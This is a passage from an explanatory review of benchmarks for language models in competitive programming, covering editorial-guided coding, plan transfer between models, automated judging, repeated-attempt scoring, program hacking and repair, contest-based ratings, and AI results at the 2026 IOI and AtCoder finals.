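The researchers also ranked each model against the human teams by adding it to the official scoreboards. A percentile of 1 means first place and 0.5 means the median team. The expert's editorials raised a model's average percentile by up to about 0.4, and editorials the model wrote itself raised it by up to about 0.2. Even with the expert's editorials, only a few models rose above 0.7. The comparison is uneven because the teams had to find the algorithms themselves but could resubmit after a rejection, while each model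 had one attempt.

### Failures that remain with the expert's editorial

DeepSeek-R1 solved 23 of the 26 easiest problems with its own editorials but only 17 with the experts'. At least six of its nine failures with the experts' editorials were therefore on problems for which it could write a correct program, so the researchers are not always right to attribute the remaining failures to implementation.

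The experts' editorials may have been harder for the model to use. They assume the reader is an experienced contestant, and all 19 models wrote longer explanations than the experts. On *Dependency Flood*, an expert reviewer found DeepSeek-R1's explanation easier to follow than the official one, although both describe the same method.

Across the 4,731 runs in all three conditions, 91 responses counted as compile errors because they contained no C++ program. Most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compile errors remained common for both models even with the expert's editorial, though wrong answers were the most common failure overall.

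Nearly every model did worse in Python than in C++, with or without an editorial. A correct algorithm can still time out in Python, so a failed Python program is weaker evidence than a failed C++ program that a model can't implement the algorithm.

The number of remaining failures also depends on how the model turns an editorial into code. In a 2026 master's thesis, also titled *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud divided this step among planning, critique, implementation and debugging agents and optimized their prompts. This raised the pass@1 of a 20-billion-parameter model from 47.0% to 59.0%. The lower figure matches GPT-OSS-20B's score with the experts' editorials, so that score was not the highest the model could reach.

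### Passing one model's plan to another

If finding and implementing an algorithm are separate skills, one model should be able to code another's solution. *Idea First, Code Later* tested this by having three open models write code from editorials by five stronger models. In every pairing, the coder did at least as well as with its own editorial. In some, it did better than with the expert's editorial, which is further evidence that the expert's isn't always the most useful.

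Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, compared how much human editorials and models' own editorials helped the models solve 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests. The models' own editorials made little difference, while human editorials helped much more. On the harder problems, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B performed about equally well with human editorials, which suggests that their scores without editorials differed mostly because one was better at finding the algorithm. On easy problems, human editorials helped neither model much, so Zhang and colleagues attribute failures there mainly to details of reasoning and implementation.

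*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest test. Each planning model wrote three plans for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. The models' optional reasoning modes were turned off, so the scores are lower than the models can achieve. The table gives pass@1, averaged over the three plans where the coder used a plan.

| Coder | No plan | Own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
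|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.9% | 17.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

Plans from GPT-5.6 Sol doubled Qwen3-4B's score but added only seven points to Gemma 3 4B's. Both models received the same plans, so the difference comes from how well they could use them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer problems from its own plans than either DeepSeek model did, so some of its failures were probably implementation errors. However, the DeepSeek models also saw the problem statements and could have corrected a faulty plan.

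These gains probably overstate the effect of knowing the algorithm, because the prompt specified "implementation-ready" plans that cover data structures, control flow and edge cases.

A poor plan can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 65.7% to 60.0% with plans by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost almost nine points with its own plans. The planning prompt prohibited deliberation and alternatives, which may have forced the model to choose a method before working through the problem.

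In one case, two models failed the same problem for different reasons. The task is to add up the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence of at most k elements in an array. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the array and count how often each element is the smallest or largest, but its program was wrong. Ministral 3 8B turned Qwen3-8B's plan into a correct program, although its own plan had failed. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it does not show how often such pairs occur.

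### Labels for faulty editorials

*Idea First, Code Later* also examined the models' editorials directly. An IOI medallist, who didn't know which model had written which editorial, reviewed 22 of them, by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for the 11 problems of one 2025 course exam. The labels cover the model's understanding of the problem, the type of algorithm and whether the algorithm is correct. An incorrect algorithm receives one of four labels, which the *Idea First, Code Later* project page defines in full:

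- The algorithm cannot solve the problem.
- The algorithm is suitable, but a mistake makes it give wrong answers.
- The algorithm gives correct answers but needs too much time or memory.
- The algorithm is both unsuitable and too slow or memory-hungry.

The expert judged 15 editorials correct, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. None of the seven incorrect ones did. For *Dependency Flood*, GPT-5's editorial tracked the longest chain of prerequisites leading to each course but not the longest chain starting from it, and a correct test needs both. For *Keep the Ordering*, DeepSeek-R1 had a correct method, but its program exceeded the time limit because it converted numbers to text at every check.

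The boundaries between labels are sometimes unclear. The expert labelled GPT-5's *Dependency Flood* method as the wrong algorithm, but judged that it needed only minor edits.

### How reliable the automated judge is

Reviewing editorials takes an expert several hours, so Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the models' editorials, using the expert-written ones as a reference. The next table compares its labels with the human expert's. The last column shows how often a judge would agree with the expert by always giving the expert's most common answer.

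| Label | Gemini 3 Pro agreed | Most common answer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Same method as the official editorial, or different | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Reason the algorithm is incorrect | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| How much editing it needs | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Gemini did better than this simple rule only at judging whether an editorial was correct. On that task, its kappa was 0.61 and its agreement was 82% (95% confidence interval about 61% to 93%). The researchers call the judge reliable at identifying why an editorial is incorrect, but seven cases are too few to establish that.

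The programs' verdicts provide a larger check on Gemini's judgments. For each of the 19 models, programs passed more often when Gemini had judged the editorial correct, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.79. Problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation, since harder problems make both faulty editorials and failed programs more likely. Programs written from editorials that Gemini had labelled correct but too slow exceeded the time limit unusually often, which somewhat supports that label.

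According to Gemini's labels, an unsuitable algorithm was the most common fault for most models, while the Claude models more often described a correct method that was too slow. Testing these conclusions would require more human labels. With only one annotator, agreement between experts cannot be measured, and the 22 editorials cover only one exam and two fairly strong models. Gemini also had only one official editorial per problem as a reference, so it may have marked valid alternative methods as wrong.

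## Repeated attempts, repair and contest scores

Contestants can't read the editorial until a contest is over, but they can use the verdict on a rejected program to correct it and submit it again. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams in ICPC contests make an average of 1.95 submissions per solved problem. Pass@k doesn't measure the ability to correct a rejected program, because it doesn't show the model its earlier failures.

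### Refine@K

Refine@K is the share of problems a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. On the first attempt, the model sees only the problem. On every later attempt, it also sees its previous program and one of the following:

- the full compiler message, if the program did not compile
- the program's output and the expected output, if it failed a sample test
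- only the type of error, if it failed a hidden test

For the problem Same Differences, a model that submitted the pairwise program would get a time-limit verdict and could try a faster method, while a model whose 32-bit total overflowed would get only a wrong-answer verdict.

A solution on the fifth attempt counts as much as one on the first. ICPC rules are stricter, adding 20 penalty minutes for each rejected submission to a problem the team eventually solves.

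Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 15 models, all now superseded, on 118 problems from 11 ICPC contests. O3-mini-high had the highest Refine@5 at 28.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 22.0% and DeepSeek-R1 at 14.4%. O3-mini-high solved 3.1 problems per contest, compared with 4.0 for bronze medalists and 7.5 for gold medalists.

They also compared feedback with fresh sampling, with up to 20 programs per problem for each method. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems with feedback. Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason at length before answering, did better with fresh samples, perhaps because after seeing a failed program they tended to reuse its flawed approach. Refine@5 can therefore show a larger gap between the two kinds of model than pass@5 would.

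### UOJ-Bench: solving, hacking and repair

To correct a program, a contestant usually has to find the error first. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested this skill separately with UOJ-Bench, published in June 2026. They took problems and human submissions from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site where users can attack each other's accepted programs. An attack, or hack, is a valid input meant to make a program fail. When one succeeds, UOJ adds the input to its tests and rejudges all accepted programs for that problem.

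In the benchmark's three tasks, models solve 672 problems, hack 1,525 faulty programs, and repair 716 faulty programs by changing at most 10% of the code. The "easy" faulty programs had failed UOJ's standard tests, while the "hard" ones had passed them before another user found an input that broke them.

In the hacking task, the model writes a short Python script that prints an input meant to break a target program. If the target were the Same Differences program with the 32-bit total, a script that prints the array of integers from 1 to 200,000 would break it. The table gives single-attempt success rates for six of the models.

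| Model | Solve | Hack, easy | Hack, hard | Repair, easy | Repair, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 18.8% | 40.3% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
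| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 probably ran with little or no extended reasoning. It averaged 1,600 tokens per hard hacking attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 20,900.

Newer models are much better at hacking. In *Beyond the Verdict*, from October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77.0% of the easy programs and 67.1% of the hard ones in a single attempt.

The hacking task includes no correct programs, but a third of the 900 USA Computing Olympiad programs in *Beyond the Verdict* are correct. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly accepted or rejected 94.8% of the programs for easier problems and 82.4% of those for harder ones. A model that rejected every program would be right about 67% of the time.

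Repeated attempts also help. With up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 hard programs and repaired 41 of 50.

Over ten rounds, GPT-OSS-120B repaired far more programs with feedback than when it started afresh each time, but feedback made little difference to hacking. The repair feedback included details of the failed test, which contests normally hide, so the gain would probably be smaller with verdicts alone. After a failed hack, the feedback showed only that the program had handled that input correctly.

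Xu, Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B on 5,060 programs with full scores and no known errors, and it found inputs that broke more than 10% of them. They deliberately took more programs from problems with many past hacks, so this is not an error rate for UOJ as a whole.

### Does solving skill predict skill at finding errors?

An early study, *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggested that a model can be much better at solving problems than at finding inputs that break faulty programs. It collected 324 Codeforces submissions judged "wrong answer", each for a different problem. The task was again to write a script that prints a failing input. Given the problem and the faulty program, o3-mini-high succeeded on 8.6%, although its Codeforces rating implied that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems. Adding a correct solution to the prompt raised its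 success rate only to 9.3%, or about two more programs.

The contrast exaggerates the difference between the skills, because Sinha and colleagues chose programs whose errors were hard to expose but did not select the problems for being equally hard to solve. They favoured submissions that had passed many tests, and removed 58 that failed on inputs generated without looking at the code.

Part of the difficulty is knowing the right output. In another test, models wrote a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, and software searched for an input on which the simple solution and the faulty program disagreed. On average, 35% of these searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the simple solution was wrong. Replacing it with a known correct solution raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1%.

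Across models, solving skill predicts hacking and repair skill well. The eight models in UOJ-Bench rank in the same order on all three tasks, except that two versions of GPT-5 swap places in hacking. Solving skill predicts less well which errors a given model will find. The next table divides the hard programs by whether the model had solved the underlying problem.

| Model and task | Success if it solved the problem | Success if it did not |
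|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, hacking | 59.7% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, repair | 67.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hacking | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, repair | 10.3% | 9.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was about twice as successful at breaking or repairing programs when it had solved the problem, but it still succeeded on about three in ten programs for problems it had not solved. Difficulty may account for part of the gap, since both tasks are easier on easier problems. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would show how much solving the problem itself helps.

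Hacking and repair don't always go together either. Of the 216 hard programs in the repair task, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 42 that it couldn't hack and hacked 37 that it couldn't repair. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that models sometimes apply a familiar fix without working out when the error occurs. For example, a model may change (a − b) % m to (a − b + m) % m, which prevents a negative remainder, but fail to construct an input where a is smaller than b.

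### CodeElo: a rating from contest placings

A pass rate doesn't show how a model compares with people. For CodeElo, Quan and colleagues placed each model in the final standings of 54 Codeforces contests from 2024 and calculated the rating that would best explain its place. A model had up to eight attempts per problem and, like human contestants, lost points for failed attempts before a success. It lost no points for time, because the researchers assumed it would answer within the first minute.

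If the n human contestants have ratings r₁ to rₙ and the model finishes in place m, its rating r is the solution of

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)), summed over i from 1 to n.

Each term is the chance that contestant i beats a model with rating r, so the sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead of the model. A higher r makes every term smaller, so a binary search can find the right rating. The best model, o1-mini, had a rating of 1578, higher than those of nearly 90% of human participants. QwQ-32B-Preview followed with 1261, and no other model exceeded 710.

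### Why ratings become unstable at the top

Suppose 100 people, all rated 1500, take part in a contest. The formula gives a model these ratings:

| Model's place | Rating |
|---|---|
| 11th | 1863 |
| 10th | 1882 |
| 2nd | 2176 |
| 1st | 2298 |

Moving from 11th to 10th place adds 19 rating points, while moving from second to first adds 122. A single problem, or one careless mistake by a rival, can therefore shift a leading model's rating by more than 100 points.

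A model that quickly solves every problem will normally finish first, and its rating then depends on who else took part, even if it submits exactly the same programs. With 1,000 contestants instead of 100, all rated 1500, first place would give a rating of 2700. If one of the original 100 had a rating of 3500, first place would give about 2900.

CodeElo is especially prone to this problem because Quan and colleagues left out the hardest contests, which most models of the time could barely attempt. Of the remaining 54 contests, 46 were for contestants rated 2100 or lower, so a strong model faces few strong opponents.

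Ratings calculated from problem difficulty have a similar weakness. On 20 problems rated 2000, a model that solves 18 has a best-fitting rating of about 2380, and one that solves 19 has about 2510. If a model solves all 20, no finite rating fits best, because a higher rating always makes a perfect score more likely. Researchers then have to assume a limit on plausible ratings, and that assumption largely determines the result.

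### LiveOIBench: subtask points and human percentiles

Informatics olympiads divide each problem into subtasks with their own limits and points. If Same Differences were an olympiad problem, it might give 30 points for arrays of up to 5,000 numbers and 70 for the full limits. The pairwise program would then earn 30 points instead of nothing.

Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used this scoring in *LiveOIBench* for 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, with the organizers' own tests. They had each model write eight programs per problem and counted the highest-scoring one. They then added up the model's points in each contest and compared the total with the official results. The human percentile is the share of contestants the model outscored, averaged over contests. The table gives four results from 2025.

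| Model | Problems fully solved | Share of points | Human percentile | Contests with a gold-medal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 67.2% | 81.8 | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 60.1% | 62.8% | 72.9 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5% | 51.3% | 71.8 | 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard effort | 47.8% | 49.2% | 59.9 | 29.2% |

The measures can rank models differently. GPT-OSS-120B at standard effort fully solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro but earned fewer points, because Gemini collected more partial credit. Their percentiles differ by 12, although their shares of the points differ by only two percentage points. When many contestants have similar scores, a few extra points can move a model ahead of a large share of contestants.

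A percentile also depends on who entered the contest, and because it can't exceed 100, it doesn't show how far a model finished ahead of everyone else.

### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 IOI

By August 2026, an AI system had passed that ceiling at the most prestigious olympiad, the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes a system that NVIDIA's researchers ran on the IOI problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. The system had the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants, but the run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

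The system used a loop called GenCorrect:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software sorts the programs into ten groups by similarity and submits one from each group.
3. The judge returns the subtask scores.
4. The model receives the best score so far on each subtask, along with three earlier programs, and writes the next batch.

Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows per problem. The researchers tested the loop with Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) and Ultra-CC (550 billion) on the 2025 IOI, where the gold threshold was 438.3.

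| Model | One program | First round | Five rounds | Best of 200 independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 360.6 | 468.2 | 461 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 343.9 | 502.0 | 505 |

The four later rounds added 107.6 points for Nano-CC and 158.1 for Ultra-CC. These gains can't be attributed to feedback alone, because each round also added 200 new programs and ten more submissions. A run with the same numbers of programs and submissions but no feedback would separate the two effects. As a rough comparison, the last column totals the best score on each subtask from 200 programs written without feedback. These totals are close to those after five rounds, which used a quarter of the submissions but five times as many programs.

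The loop helped less on the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where Ultra-CC's average rose from 9.0 to 9.6 of the 12 problems. The researchers suggest that ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less feedback than subtask scores do.

The live IOI run expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and used tests written by the model to choose which ten to submit. Five later runs of the standard loop averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score lies within that range, so it doesn't show that the changes helped. The lowest of the five scores was slightly below the best contestant's, so the system's lead was not guaranteed.

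### OpenAI's wins at AtCoder

In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Tokyo for some of the world's best competitive programmers. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), it solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. In the heuristic division, where contestants try to get the highest score on an open-ended task, OpenAI had come second a year earlier, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. This time, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's result.

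Repeated attempts also helped in the algorithm division. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system finished with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, but two hours in, it had made several failed attempts at two of the problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, so a score based on first attempts would have counted neither. The match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored.

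### What contest scores leave out

Submission limits don't restrict how many programs a system can write and discard. At the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA's system could generate up to 1,800 programs per problem but submit only 50. If its responses were as long as in the 2025 tests, the six problems took about 900 million tokens. It used up to 760 processors at once, while each contestant worked alone. The researchers acknowledge that the resources were not equal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system also used extra computing power during the contest, but the published accounts don't give the amount or the number of discarded programs.

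*Beyond the Verdict* introduced a model that looks for errors in a program without access to the contest's judge, so its feedback doesn't count as a submission. With this model's help, GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385.46 on the 2026 IOI problems, compared with 334.6 when it relied on the judge's feedback. Both versions kept to 50 submissions per problem, but they used different amounts of computation.

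Comparing models at equal cost instead of per attempt can reverse their ranking. At the prices that Xu, Zhou and colleagues list, one attempt by Gemini 3 Pro to hack a hard UOJ program cost about 26 cents, enough for about 400 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini was more than twice as successful in a single attempt, but GPT-OSS-120B did better for the same money.

Like pass rates, contest scores don't reflect differences in speed within the time limit, although subtasks give more points to faster algorithms in a few large steps. Researchers could time the accepted programs from these contests the way PerfArena does, but the published results include only points, placings and problems solved.
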